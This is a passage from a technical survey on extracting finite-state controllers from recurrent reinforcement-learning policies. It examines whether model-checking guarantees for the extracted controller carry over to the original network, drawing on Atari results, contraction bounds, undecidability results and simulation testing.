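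An extracted controller can earn the same average return as the network and still violate a specification that the network meets. Suppose that in the corridor a wrong turn after the cue L leads over a cliff, a wrong turn after R leads only to a dead end, and the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal. A network that always turns left and a controller that always turns right both earn 1/2 on average. The network meets the specification P≤0.1(◇ cliff) because it never goes over the cliff, but the controller violates it by going over in half of all runs.

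This can't happen on Lexpop's reachability models, where the value is the same probability that a specification would bound. But the network's value is still an estimate. Hudák and colleagues simulate 512 environments for 600 steps each, which usually gives more than 2,000 runs, and they count unfinished runs as failures. With that many runs, the standard error for a probability near 0.6 is about 0.01. On the drone model the networks reached 0.61 and the controllers 0.58, so the networks could well meet a required probability of 0.6 while the controllers miss it.

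Agreement on actions can also be misleading when most of the actions are the same. An average run of the corridor has eleven decisions, and ten of them are "forward". A controller that gets those ten right but always takes the wrong turn agrees with a perfect network on 91% of steps and never reaches the goal.

Perfect agreement on a sample does not guarantee that the network satisfies every property the controller does. For example, a network that loses the cue only after 100 corridor steps and then always turns left will usually match the correct two-node controller in all of 1,000 recorded runs. But it fails in about 1.3 of every 100,000 runs, so it violates P≤0.00001(◇ fail), which the controller meets.

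More random runs would help only slowly, so it makes sense to also test histories chosen for their difficulty. *Differentiable Exact Learning* cites the Neural GPU, an earlier network that could add random binary numbers a hundred times longer than those in its training data but failed on some sums with long carries. The researchers therefore also tested their networks on every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, such as 777 and 222. A network passed at a given length only if every action matched the expert's.

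The network and the extracted controller can receive the same verdict even when their success probabilities differ widely. If the specification requires a success probability of at least 0.5, a network at 0.55 and a controller at 0.95 both pass.

### Scores and machine sizes on Atari games

The best-known fidelity results are from the six Atari games in Koul and colleagues' 2019 study. Their networks had 32 GRU units after four image-processing layers. For each game they tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes, with 64 or 128 units for the memory and 100 or 400 for the observations. The ranges below cover all four combinations, and a dash means the machine needed no fine-tuning.

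| Game | Network's score | Score with QBNs inserted | Score after fine-tuning | Nodes recorded | Nodes after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | – | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

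Minimisation did not change any of the scores. In four games the machines matched the network or came within three points of it. The best machines reached 55% of the network's score in Breakout and 79% in Space Invaders.

The matching scores are weaker evidence than they look. A score of 21 is the maximum in Pong, so two policies can both reach it while playing differently. The Freeway policy goes up at every step, so a one-node machine can copy it. The games were also deterministic, so a deterministic policy that starts from the same position always produces the same run. A matching score is therefore little evidence of what the machine would do in any other run.

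Koul and colleagues traced the losses to rare parts of the games that the QBNs reconstructed poorly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The machine didn't press it, so the game timed out.

This can't be the whole explanation for Breakout. A full board is worth 432 points, and all four machines scored less than that, so at least some of their runs must have ended before the board was clear. The losses don't seem inherent in the method. Danesh and colleagues later extracted Space Invaders machines that scored 1,820. Their Breakout machines scored 404 when the network was trained with A3C, the same algorithm as before, but 758 and 763 when it was trained with a stronger one, R2D2, so those two must have got past the first board.

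### Why rare states matter most for safety

A QBN is trained to reduce its average reconstruction error over the recorded hidden states. If the agent needs to press fire once in 5,000 steps, that step has a weight of only 1/5,000 in the average, so a QBN can reconstruct it badly and still have a low average error. Fine-tuning on recorded runs gives the step just as little weight. But the step has a far larger effect on the score, because the rest of the run depends on it.

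Safety specifications often concern only such moments. Suppose a specification allows a crash in at most one run in 1,000, the network crashes in one run in 2,000, and the controller crashes in one run in 500. Only the network meets the specification, although both avoid a crash in at least 99.8% of runs. A test of 1,000 runs could easily miss the difference, since the controller has a 14% chance of never crashing during the test and the network has a 39% chance of crashing at least once.

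Model checking covers rare states because the equations include every pair that the controller can reach, however rarely. If the controller fails to press fire when it should, the check will detect the error. But the check can't detect the network's failure to press fire if the extracted controller does press it.

Koul and colleagues called for ways of training QBNs that capture rare but critical states. Carr and colleagues' loop partly meets this need when it starts new training runs in critical states, because it picks those states by how badly the controller performs there, not by how often they occur.

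### When the controller has too little memory

The extracted controller can match the network poorly because of how it was trained or because it has too few memory nodes. Hudák and colleagues separated these causes in a test on avoid-large, a set of 7,056 POMDPs with up to 45,000 states each, in which obstacles move back and forth in different places. The same policy has to work in all of them, so its memory has to handle uncertainty about the environment as well as the state.

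As training improved the network on this problem, the gap between the network and the extracted controllers grew. The researchers then trained the SIG surrogate again without its discrete layers, so its GRU passed a continuous hidden state from step to step. This version matched the original network, so they concluded that the gap came from the limit on memory, not the training process.

The comparison is fair because all the policies ran on the same POMDPs. For another problem, with moving obstacles, the researchers plot the network's value on the training POMDPs against the controller's worst value over the whole family. The gap between these values includes both the value lost in extraction and the value the network itself would lose on unfamiliar POMDPs.

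Removing the discrete layers lifted the cap of ten nodes, but it also removed the rounding to single nodes and the random noise that SIG adds in training, so the test doesn't show which of these changes mattered. If the cap alone causes the gap, a controller with 50 or 100 nodes should close most of it, but the induced chain would be larger. If the network's actions depend on small differences in its hidden state, adding nodes would narrow the gap much more slowly.

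### Does minimisation hide how the policy works?

Danesh and colleagues object that minimisation combines nodes with different meanings. In their example from Ms. Pac-Man, a single node in a minimised machine had outgoing transitions for the start of the game, a moment with a ghost close by, a moment with no ghost near, and the end of the game.

They start from the unminimised machine instead and simplify only how it is drawn. They replace each chain of single-successor nodes with one arrow, draw loops that the policy goes through only once as straight lines, and merge parallel arrows between two nodes. This leaves the decision points, the nodes where the next node depends on the observation. One Bowling machine had 630 nodes but only five decision points.

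Next they tested whether the decisions mattered. At each decision point they removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most frequent branch instead. If the score didn't drop, they left the branch out. In all seven Atari games they studied, this removed every decision point without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that doesn't depend on the screen. In Pong, the one real decision had depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and either branch won the point.

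A policy can change its actions and keep its score. Pruning mattered in control tasks with random elements. A machine for landing a spacecraft kept 184 of its 195 decision points, which suggests that it used what it observed.

Minimisation can greatly distort how much a machine appears to rely on observations, as it did in Boxing. One recorded machine had 1,274 nodes and no decision points, so it was a list of actions to play back. The minimised version had 19 nodes, all of them decision points. This probably happened because the transition table was mostly empty. Each node in the list had a known successor for only one of 1,270 observations, which left more than 99.9% of the table blank, so the algorithm could merge almost any nodes that shared an action. The merged machine then needed the observations to choose the right successor at each step of the recorded run.

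Machines extracted for Pong have even led to opposite descriptions. Koul and colleagues concluded from their minimised machine that the policy needs no memory, because each observation leads to the same action whatever came before. The pruned machine of Danesh and colleagues uses only memory, not the observations. In a deterministic game both descriptions can fit the same run, because the picture on the screen and the number of steps so far carry the same information.

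The loss of meaning is a minor problem for verification, since minimising a complete table doesn't change the controller's behaviour. A failed check can still be interpreted, because each critical pair includes the environment's state, which gives the ghost's position even if the memory node doesn't.

### Are the discrete states really there?

A deeper objection is that the network may have no discrete states to extract. Kolen gave two arguments for this in *Fool's Gold* (1994).

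The first is that nearby hidden states need not stay close together. One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. Two numbers that start 0.001 apart are 0.002 apart after one step and about 0.5 apart after nine. Kolen also built a network with three memory units that behaves similarly. A thousand hidden states that started within a ball of radius 0.01 were giving different outputs by step 17, and by step 50 they had spread over the whole region the network can reach. In systems like these, states that an extraction method puts in the same group will eventually separate, however small the group is.

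The second argument is that the choice of groups can determine what kind of machine appears. For example, an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is left (l) or right (r) of a line. The notes contain a run of r's, then about as many l's, and so on. To recognise such sequences for wheels of every speed, a machine has to count without limit, which no finite automaton can do. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the sequences belong to a still more complex class of languages, although the wheel is the same. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias makes a continuous system look like a finite automaton.

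Later work established when extracted states reflect structure in the network itself. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mirror the states of the smallest machine for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN means discrete-time recurrent neural network) gives the conditions for this correspondence. Each machine state needs its own region of hidden states, and the regions must not overlap. For every input, all points in a region must give the right output and move into the region of the correct next state.

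The one-neuron corridor network passes this test. Its hidden state h stays between 0.5 and 1.25 after the cue L, and between −1.25 and −0.5 after R. Each corridor step replaces h with tanh(2h), which maps the first interval into the range from 0.76 to 0.99. Even if noise shifted h by as much as 0.25 at every corridor step, h would stay in the same interval and the network would retain the cue.

If the corridor step is 0.9 · h instead, the sign still never changes without noise, so the groups are still right and the network still behaves like the two-node controller. But its memory isn't robust, because h shrinks towards zero and a shift of only 0.001 per step in the wrong direction flips the sign after 38 steps.

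Casey's proof applies to robust computation, and noise rules out much non-robust computation. Casey (1998) showed in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* that networks with noise in their hidden states can perform only finite-state computations. Maass and Orponen (1996) proved a similar result in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* for arbitrarily small noise in a wide class of continuous systems. However, these theorems put no useful limit on the number of states, and a machine with billions of states would not help a verifier.

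In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) trained seven networks with two hidden units on strings from the Tomita grammars. They extracted an automaton from each network on a 200-by-200 grid and again on a 500-by-500 grid. If a network is a finite machine, the automaton should stop growing as the grid gets finer.

For the first grammar, the extracted automaton had two states on both grids. For the second, it grew from 341 states on one grid to 881 on the other. The automata for grammars 3 and 7 grew in the same way, and all three still did so after 10,000 passes through the data. The other four of the seven networks ended up finite-state. One of them had learned all its training strings by pass 371, but its automaton still had 2,564 states. One pass later, after its weights had changed by only 0.004, it gave the correct four-state automaton. Blair and Pollack regard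 this as strong evidence, though not proof, of a sudden change to finite-state behaviour. Two networks that seem the same on every test can therefore differ in whether a small controller can describe them exactly.

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) followed how automaton states form in a network with 100 hidden units trained to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They gave two strings the same automaton state only if the network's hidden states for them coincided, so they did not have to choose a grid or clusters.

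At first the automaton was a tree with a separate branch for every training string. When the training error reached zero, hidden states began to merge, and they kept merging until the automaton was finite. At that point the network, which had trained on strings of at most ten symbols, became correct on much longer strings, tested up to length 10,000. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every possible future output, which is the condition for merging to be harmless.

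Van Rossem and Saxe argue that hidden states merge because the output varies smoothly with the hidden state. If two nearby hidden states should give the same outputs and one already does, moving the other closer to it reduces the error. Their theory predicts that merging needs enough data and small initial weights, so it won't happen in every network. Their task is also far simpler than a POMDP in which a network learns from rewards.

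Kolen's objection therefore applies only to some networks, and refining the partition can help identify them. The objection matters less for the controller itself, since Kolen grants that the network's real dynamics may be irrelevant if one uses the network only to design a finite machine and then discards the network.

### Transitions that no recording contains

Every method that learns from recorded runs must specify what the controller does in situations that never occurred in those runs, and the methods differ in how they determine that behavior.

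| Method | What the controller does for an unseen pair of node and observation |
|---|---|
| QBN table with minimisation | whatever allowed the nodes to merge |
| QBN table completed by running the modified network | what the modified network does from the decoded hidden state |
| L* | what the original network does after a history that leads to the node |
| Alergia | nothing, because there are no counts, so the user has to supply a default |
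| SIG | what the surrogate does when it receives that pair |

L* matches the network most closely because it queries the network directly. But it queries only one history per node, and the network's output might differ for another history that leads to the same node. A QBN's decoded hidden state may be a vector that no run of the original network produces.

Control tasks with random elements suggest what the blanks can cost. In the deterministic Atari games of Danesh and colleagues, the minimised machines scored the same as the recorded ones. In the landing task, the score fell from 180 to 165 with one pair of bottleneck sizes and from 205 to 147 with the other. Minimisation should leave the behaviour unchanged, so the likeliest cause is that new runs reached entries that had been blank. (Chance variation between test runs may account for part of the drop.)

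When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness added, different runs passed through mostly different nodes. Recording more runs would therefore keep adding nodes without filling in the transition table. The researchers suggest that either the quantisation is inadequate or the network has memorised many separate action sequences and follows whichever fits best.

When an agent's actions affect what it sees next, a recording contains only the sequences that its own behaviour produces. *Differentiable Exact Learning* cites a proof about agents that read, write and move on a grid. It shows that if the possible inputs are restricted, no algorithm can learn every such agent's policy from polynomially many recordings of polynomial length.

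Suppose the corridor lights flicker at one corridor step in 10,000, and flickering is a separate observation. A recording of 10,000 steps contains about 8,200 corridor steps, so it has a 44% chance of missing the flicker entirely and leaving the controller's entries for it blank. To measure how much the resulting blanks matter, one can fill them in any way, mark the pairs of environment state and memory node that use them, and use the model of the environment to compute the probability of ever reaching a marked pair.

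The probability of reaching a marked pair is about 0.0009 here. Two controllers that differ only in the blank entries behave identically until they reach such a pair, so their probabilities of success differ by at most 0.0009. If the requirement is 0.99, how the blanks are filled hardly matters unless the controller's probability of success is very close to that threshold. It can determine whether the controller meets a requirement of 0.9999, and the sensible next step in that case is to run the network on histories that contain a flicker.

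## Does a guarantee for the controller hold for the original network?

According to Carr and colleagues, a guarantee for the controller doesn't carry over directly to the original network, because the controller is only a prediction of what the network would do. The equations that a model checker solves don't include the network's weights, so any conclusion about the network also requires showing that the controller and the network behave alike.

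Extraction with a QBN involves three policies: the original network, the modified network with rounding in its loop, and the controller. If the transition table is complete, the controller is the modified network written as a table, so a proof about either holds for both. That proof need not hold for the original network, even if the original and modified networks earn similar scores.

### A network that fails where its controller succeeds

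A network for the corridor can violate a specification that the controller extracted from it meets. One such network stores a single number, h. The cue sets h to 1 for L and −1 for R, each corridor step multiplies h by 0.9, and the agent turns right at the junction only if h is below −0.1.

After the cue L, h stays positive and the agent always turns left, correctly. After R, h rises from −1 towards zero. It is −0.109 after 21 corridor steps and −0.098 after 22, and from then on the agent wrongly turns left. A corridor has 22 or more steps with probability 0.9²² ≈ 0.098. (Here 0.9 is the chance that the corridor continues, which equals the factor in the network only by coincidence.) Half of all runs have the cue R, so the network fails with probability 0.049 and succeeds with probability 0.951.

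We can extract a controller by rounding h to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1 after every step and passing the rounded value to the next step. After the cue R, each corridor step turns −1 into −0.9, which rounds back to −1. The resulting three-node controller never loses the cue and succeeds with probability 1, so it meets the specification P≥0.99(◇ goal), which the original network does not meet.

The table and the model check are both correct, but the rounding removed a memory leak that the original network still has. Something similar may have happened in Omlin and Giles's experiments, where the extracted automata made far fewer errors than the networks.

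A thousand simulated runs would reveal this failure, since about 49 of them would end in a wrong turn. With a threshold of −0.0001 instead of −0.1, the network would fail in only about one run in 21,000, so a thousand runs would most likely contain no failures.

### The controller can also look worse than the network

Carr and colleagues say that their QBN sits directly before the network's output layer, and that the same discrete state, action and observation may lead to different nodes. This can happen if the network keeps using its exact hidden state and we round only the recorded states, but not if the rounding is inside the loop. In that case, one could sample each transition many times and make the memory update random, using the sampled frequencies as probabilities. Carr and colleagues mention this option but decided that it wasn't worth the extra sampling.

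The method gives a poor controller when applied to the unaltered corridor network. After the cue R, h rounds to −1 for the first six corridor steps and to 0 after that, because it goes from −0.531 at the sixth step to −0.478 at the seventh. So node −1 has two recorded successors on the observation "corridor", itself and node 0. In a long recording, about 10% of the corridor steps from node −1 lead to node 0, and the same happens with node +1.

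A controller with these random updates has a 0.522 probability of still having the cue when it reaches the junction. Otherwise it is in node 0, where nothing distinguishes the two cues, so it turns correctly half the time on average, whatever probabilities we give its actions there. Its probability of success is 0.522 + 0.478/2 ≈ 0.761.

The network's success probability is 0.951. If the specification requires 0.9, the network meets it and the controller fails, and an extraction loop would add memory or retrain a network that was already good enough. If we instead keep only the most common successor of each node, node −1 always leads back to itself and the controller succeeds with probability 1 again. The same recording of the network can therefore produce a controller that succeeds with probability 1 or 0.761, depending on how we resolve the conflicting transitions.

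The low value comes from the grouping, which rounds both h = −0.478 and h = 0.478 to 0 even though the network can still act on the difference. A better grouping puts the boundary at −0.1, where the network's action changes. A controller with one node for each side of this boundary, and random updates fitted as before, succeeds with probability 0.951, exactly the same as the network. It is still a different policy, because it can lose the cue at the first corridor step, whereas the network never fails within the first 20 steps. The network would therefore satisfy a specification that forbids failure in the first 20 steps, and the controller would violate it.

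### If the policies nearly agree at every step

A guarantee for the controller does carry over to the original network under certain conditions. Suppose that after every possible history, the probabilities that the network and the controller give to any set of actions differ by at most e, which means that their action distributions are within e of each other in total variation.

We can then imagine running the two policies side by side. As long as both have the same history, we can draw their actions jointly so that they coincide with probability at least 1 − e. If the actions coincide, we can let the environment respond in the same way to both, so the histories remain the same. Both runs are therefore identical for H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H. For every event that the first H steps decide, this gives

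|P(event under the network) − P(event under the controller)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H.

With e = 0.001 and H = 100, the right-hand side is 0.095. If the controller reaches the goal within 100 steps with probability 0.99, the network does so with probability at least 0.895. To guarantee a probability of at least 0.98 for the network, we would need e to be at most about 0.0001.

Bian and Abate (2017) proved this bound for Markov chains in general in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*. Their condition, called ε-bisimulation, pairs states that have the same labels and can match each other's transitions to within a probability of ε. The theorem also covers chains with uncountably many states, which matters here because the network's memory is a vector of real numbers. They also show that no smaller bound holds in every case. For example, if a controller always stays on a mountain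 path and the network steps off it with probability 0.001 at each step, the probability that the network has left the path after 100 steps is 0.095, which equals the bound.

Bian and Abate apply the bound only to formulas with a deadline. As H grows, 1 − (1 − e)^H approaches 1, and the bound becomes uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A better proof would not remove this limitation. In the mountain path example, the controller stays on the path forever with probability 1 and the network with probability 0, even if we reduce e from 0.001 to one in a billion.

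Tasks that end are an exception. If a run under the controller takes N steps on average, the probability that the two runs ever diverge is at most e · N, because each step adds at most e and steps after the end add nothing. The model checker can compute N exactly from the induced Markov chain, using the equations for expected rewards. If N is 50 and e is 0.001, the network's and the controller's probabilities of reaching the goal differ by at most 0.05, even with no limit on the number of steps.

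The condition on e is the hard part because it must hold after every history, and a sample contains only some of them. In the corridor, the constructed network and its three-node controller disagree on fewer than 0.5% of all decisions. But after the cue R and 22 corridor steps they disagree completely, so the only valid value of e is 1.

### If errors in the memory fade

The number of histories is unlimited, but the network applies the same update rule f after each of them. A property of this rule can therefore cover all histories at once. The useful property is that the update brings any two hidden states closer together when both receive the same observation,

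‖f(h, z) − f(h′, z)‖ ≤ c · ‖h − h′‖,

for some fixed c below 1. Mathematicians call such an update contracting, and Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a network with such an update stable.

Let D_t be the distance after t steps between the network's hidden state and the rounded one in the controller, when both have received the same observations. The next update shrinks this distance to at most c · D_t, and rounding then adds at most r:

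D_{t+1} ≤ c · D_t + r.

The distance starts at D₀ = 0 and is at most r after one step, r + c·r after two, r + c·r + c²·r after three, and so on. It stays below r / (1 − c) however long the run is.

In the constructed corridor network, c is 0.9. The rounding moves −0.9 to −1, so r is 0.1 and the bound is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. The actual distance approaches 1 because the controller stays at −1 while the network's h goes to zero. Since −1 is 0.9 away from the threshold at −0.1, an error of up to 1 can change the turn, so the guarantee may not carry over to the network.

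Finer rounding helps. If we round h to the nearest multiple of 0.01, r is 0.005 and the bound is 0.05. The controller has about 60 nodes instead of three. Following the cue R, its memory value is −0.11 after 22 corridor steps and −0.10 after 23, so it makes its first mistake one step later than the network. It succeeds with probability 0.956, so, like the network, it fails the 0.99 requirement.

With the error bound, we can also prove something about the network from the controller alone:

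- If the controller's value is −0.15 or less, the network's h must be below −0.1, so the network turns right.
- If the controller's value is −0.05 or more, the network's h must be above −0.1, so the network turns left.
- In between, the network might turn either way.

After the cue R and 19 to 27 corridor steps, the controller's value is in the uncertain range. If the network turns correctly in all of these cases, it fails only after 28 or more steps and succeeds with probability 0.974. If it turns wrongly in all of them, it succeeds with probability 0.932. The true probability must lie between these two bounds, so the network violates a requirement of 0.99 and meets one of 0.93. A model checker can compute both bounds by treating the uncertain turns first as correct and then as wrong.

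This works because the network's choice is clear-cut on either side of the threshold. Many policies instead use a softmax to turn action scores into probabilities. If the memory error changes no score by more than η, the total variation e is at most η/2, and we can apply the earlier bound. But the result may be too weak to use. With a memory error of 0.05 and scores that change twice as fast as the memory, η is 0.1 and e is at most 0.05. Over 100 steps, the probabilities could differ by as much as 0.994.

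### How to get a contracting network

A plain recurrent network with tanh units is contracting if W_h, the matrix that multiplies the old hidden state, shortens every vector by at least some fixed factor. For the LSTM, Miller and Hardt derive limits on the size of each gate's weights, and they call these limits fairly restrictive. Even under these limits, they prove only that a block of several consecutive updates is contracting.

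In Miller and Hardt's tests on text, music and travel queries, every network they trained without constraints was unstable. They then retrained the networks, correcting the weights after each step so that the stability conditions held. The plain recurrent networks did as well as before or nearly so. The LSTM did as well as before on music and almost as well on travel queries, but it became clearly worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, rose from 95.7 to 113.2.

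Newer architectures are contracting by design. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a paper on robot control, uses recurrent equilibrium networks, which are contracting for any parameter values, so training needs no corrections. Its definition of contraction is slightly looser than Miller and Hardt's because distances may first grow by a factor K, as long as they then shrink at a rate ρ below 1. The rounding argument still works and gives a bound of K · r / (1 − ρ).

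### Shrinking errors and long memory

A contracting update shrinks useful differences between hidden states as well as errors. If two histories have different cues followed by the same k corridor steps, the distance between their hidden states is at most c^k times what it was after the cue. Miller and Hardt conclude that stable models can't have long-term memory, and they prove that a version of the network that reads only a fixed number of recent inputs gives nearly the same output.

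Hammer and Tiño (2003) had reached a similar result in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*. A definite memory machine is one whose output depends only on a fixed number of its latest inputs. Such a machine loses the cue if the corridor is longer than that number of steps.

A contracting network can still remember for a long time if c is close to 1, but the error bound grows. To keep half of the difference between the cues after 100 steps, c has to be at least 0.9931. The factor 1/(1 − c) is then about 145, compared with 10 in the constructed network. Keeping the memory error below 0.05 would require rounding to about 2,900 levels between −1 and 1. That is manageable for one memory number, but the number of possible combinations multiplies with each additional one.

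The one-neuron network from earlier, which replaces h with tanh(2h), avoids the conflict because it is contracting only in places. Near zero, its update doubles distances, which keeps the two cues apart. Where |h| is at least 0.5, the update multiplies distances by 0.84 or less, so small errors fade. The rounding described earlier sends every value of h that occurs after the cue L to 0.9 and every value after R to −0.9. The controller and the network therefore make the same turn after every history, so whatever we prove about the controller is also true of the network.

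For a network with a hidden state of dozens of numbers, someone would have to find such regions and prove that every observation takes every hidden state in a region to the correct next region. The proof concerns only one step at a time, so it doesn't require unrolling the network. But it has to hold for every point in a high-dimensional region, including points far from any recorded run. Miller and Hardt found that networks that violate their stability conditions often behave like stable ones on real data. This suggests that suitable regions may be common, though measurements on data can't show that they cover every history.

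### Distillation with a formal bound

Distillation means training a simpler policy to imitate a more complex one, so extracting a controller is a form of it. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, developed a version with an error bound. Their setting differs from a POMDP with a known model because the agent sees the full state, the state space is continuous, and the environment's model is unknown.

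One method uses runs of a trained policy to learn an encoder that assigns each real state to one of finitely many discrete states, a model of the transitions between discrete states, and a distilled policy that chooses actions based on the discrete state. A model checker can then analyse the distilled policy in the discrete model.

The bound depends on how well the model predicts. At each state that the distilled policy visits, we compare the true distribution over the next discrete state with the predicted one. The average total variation between them is the loss L. For the goal of reaching a target, the average difference between the true and the predicted values is at most

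γ · L / (1 − γ),

where γ is a discount factor, so that reaching the target after t steps counts as γ^t instead of 1. With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, the bound is 0.099.

Because of the discount, the value is not a probability. With γ = 0.99, a controller that always succeeds in the corridor would have a discounted value of about 0.90. Raising γ toward 1 brings the value closer to the probability but makes the bound larger. The bound is also an average over the states that the policy visits. To get a bound for an individual state, Delgrange and colleagues divide by how often the policy visits it, so the guarantee is weakest for the rare states that matter most to a safety specification.

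Delgrange and colleagues can't easily measure L from samples, so they estimate a larger quantity, the average probability that the model gave to outcomes other than the one that occurred. About 22,000 steps are enough to estimate this quantity to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. But it is large whenever the environment is random, even if the model is perfect. At a corridor step, a perfect model gives probability 0.9 to continuing and 0.1 to the junction, so the average is 0.18. With γ = 0.99, an average of 0.18 over all steps would give a bound of almost 18, which is too large to constrain a value between 0 and 1.

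Most importantly for transfer, the bound compares the distilled policy in the model with the same policy in the real environment, so it doesn't cover the original network. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), which improves the method, reports that the distilled policies sometimes outperform the originals. It attributes this to distillation removing some of the original policy's fragility. The improvement is welcome if one plans to use the distilled policy, but it also means that the two policies differ, as the leaky corridor network and its perfect controller do.

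*The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange et al., 2023) extends the approach to POMDPs. The agent learns a model with discrete or nearly discrete states, and a second network that updates a belief over those states after each action and observation. The policy acts on this belief. Training requires access to the true state, which a simulator can usually provide, but the finished policy needs only the observations.

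They prove that the average difference between the policy's value in the real POMDP and in the learned one is at most a weighted sum of losses that measure errors in the predicted rewards, transitions and observations, and in the belief. Some of the weights include the factor 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a combined transition, belief and observation loss of 0.001 allows a difference of 9.9, where the highest possible return is 100. They also train the belief network on a substitute for the loss in the theorem, and the guarantee applies only as this substitute approaches zero.

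A second theorem concerns whether histories with similar memories can be treated alike, which is close to the question that extraction raises. If two histories lead to similar beliefs, their values must also be similar, up to an error that again grows for rare histories. No comparable guarantee holds for an ordinary recurrent network, whose hidden states come from training on reward alone. But Avalos and colleagues obtain the guarantee by replacing the recurrent network with a different architecture, not by certifying an existing one, and they leave formally verified POMDP policies to future work.

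### No algorithm can compare every network with a controller

Ideally, a program could take any network and any controller and determine whether they behave the same. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* notes that this comparison takes polynomial time for two deterministic finite automata.

In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that the problem is undecidable for networks that assign probabilities to strings, use rectified linear units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise) and calculate with unlimited precision.

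1. A recurrent network of this kind can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. One unit stays at 0 while the machine is running and changes to 1 when it halts.
2. They connect this unit to the output. While it is 0, the network behaves like a very simple automaton with one state, which at every step either writes another symbol or stops, each with probability 1/2. If the unit ever changes, so do the probabilities.
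3. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly if the machine never halts. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine halts, none can decide equivalence either.

No algorithm can therefore compute a distance between such networks and automata, because the distance would be zero exactly when the two are equivalent.

The construction also works for a policy in the corridor. Suppose the network stores the cue perfectly, simulates a Turing machine while it walks along the corridor, and turns the wrong way if the machine has halted. The network matches the two-node controller if and only if the machine never halts. Corridors of every length can occur, so this is also the only case in which the network succeeds with probability 1. Deciding whether such a network succeeds with probability 1 is therefore as hard as the halting problem.

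The theorem rules out a method that works for all networks, but a proof for a particular network is still possible, such as the one for tanh(2h). Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether the result extends to other units, such as tanh.

Approximate comparison is easier in principle. If the probabilities that a network gives to all strings add up to 1, we can decide whether it differs from an automaton by more than some c on any single string. We check strings until the remaining ones have a total probability below c under both. Doing this for a network in the corridor, with both cues and every length up to 100, would take 202 histories and leave out less than 0.003% of all runs. But the corridor has only two histories of each length. With ten possible observations at every step, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ histories of length 100. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that approximate comparison is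 NP-hard if we consider only strings up to a given length, and that exact comparison is harder still.

Equivalence between the network and the controller is decidable on a real computer, because limited precision makes the number of hidden states finite. A program could in principle follow both through every combination of hidden state and memory node and compare their actions, but there are usually far too many combinations to check.

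According to Marzouk and de la Higuera, the approximate comparison remains NP-hard even if the network uses only two bits for each number. The network in that proof has no memory, and the difficulty comes from the automaton, which moves between its states at random. The result is relevant to controllers with random memory updates, such as those from SIG, but it doesn't show that a low-precision network is hard to compare with a deterministic controller. A network with eight memory numbers of two bits each has only 65,536 hidden states, so a program can check them all. Such a network is already a finite-state controller small enough for a model checker to handle directly.

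## What can be done when the guarantee does not carry over?

If an extracted controller meets its specification but nobody can show that the network behaves the same way, there are still several ways to get a guarantee about the system that will run. They differ in what they guarantee and for which object.

| Response | What it establishes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the controller instead of the network | the exact probability that the controller meets the specification | any performance lost in extraction |
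| Test the network in simulation | with some confidence, that the network rarely fails | a great many runs if failures are rare |
| Search for failures with a learned automaton | real failures of the network, or with some confidence that they are rare among randomly drawn inputs | many queries, and inputs that may not resemble real runs |
| Verify the network directly | what the network does on every run up to some length, and sometimes on all runs | computing time that grows quickly with length and network size |
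| Block unsafe actions while the network runs | that the network and the blocking program together never reach a bad state | a second program that has to run alongside the network |

### Running the controller instead of the network

The simplest response is to deploy the controller and discard the network. The guarantee then applies to the policy that runs, because that is the policy the model checker analysed. Carr and colleagues set out to find a finite-memory policy that meets the specification, and they use the network to find one.

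A controller also takes little compute to run, because each step needs little more than a table lookup. If the observations are images, though, part of the original network has to stay. In Koul and colleagues' Atari machines, trained layers turn each image into one of the observation codes. The proof then holds only if those layers produce the codes that the POMDP's observation function specifies.

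Deploying the extracted controller instead of the network can reduce performance. The loss was often small in Lexpop's experiments but large in Breakout. Extraction can also improve a policy. The leaky corridor network, which multiplies its memory by 0.9 at every corridor step, sometimes loses the cue, but its three-node controller never does, so there is no reason to deploy the network once that controller is available.

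The other responses are worth their cost when the network performs much better than any controller small enough to check.

### Testing the network in simulation

Simulation treats the network as a black box, so it works for any architecture. Suppose the network fails in a fraction p of all runs. If the runs are independent, n of them all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Lexpop evaluates its networks in 512 parallel environments, so take one run from each. The probability that all 512 succeed is 5% when

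(1 − p)^512 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/512) ≈ 0.0058.

If a network completes 512 runs without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in less than about 0.6% of runs. A network that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing this test.

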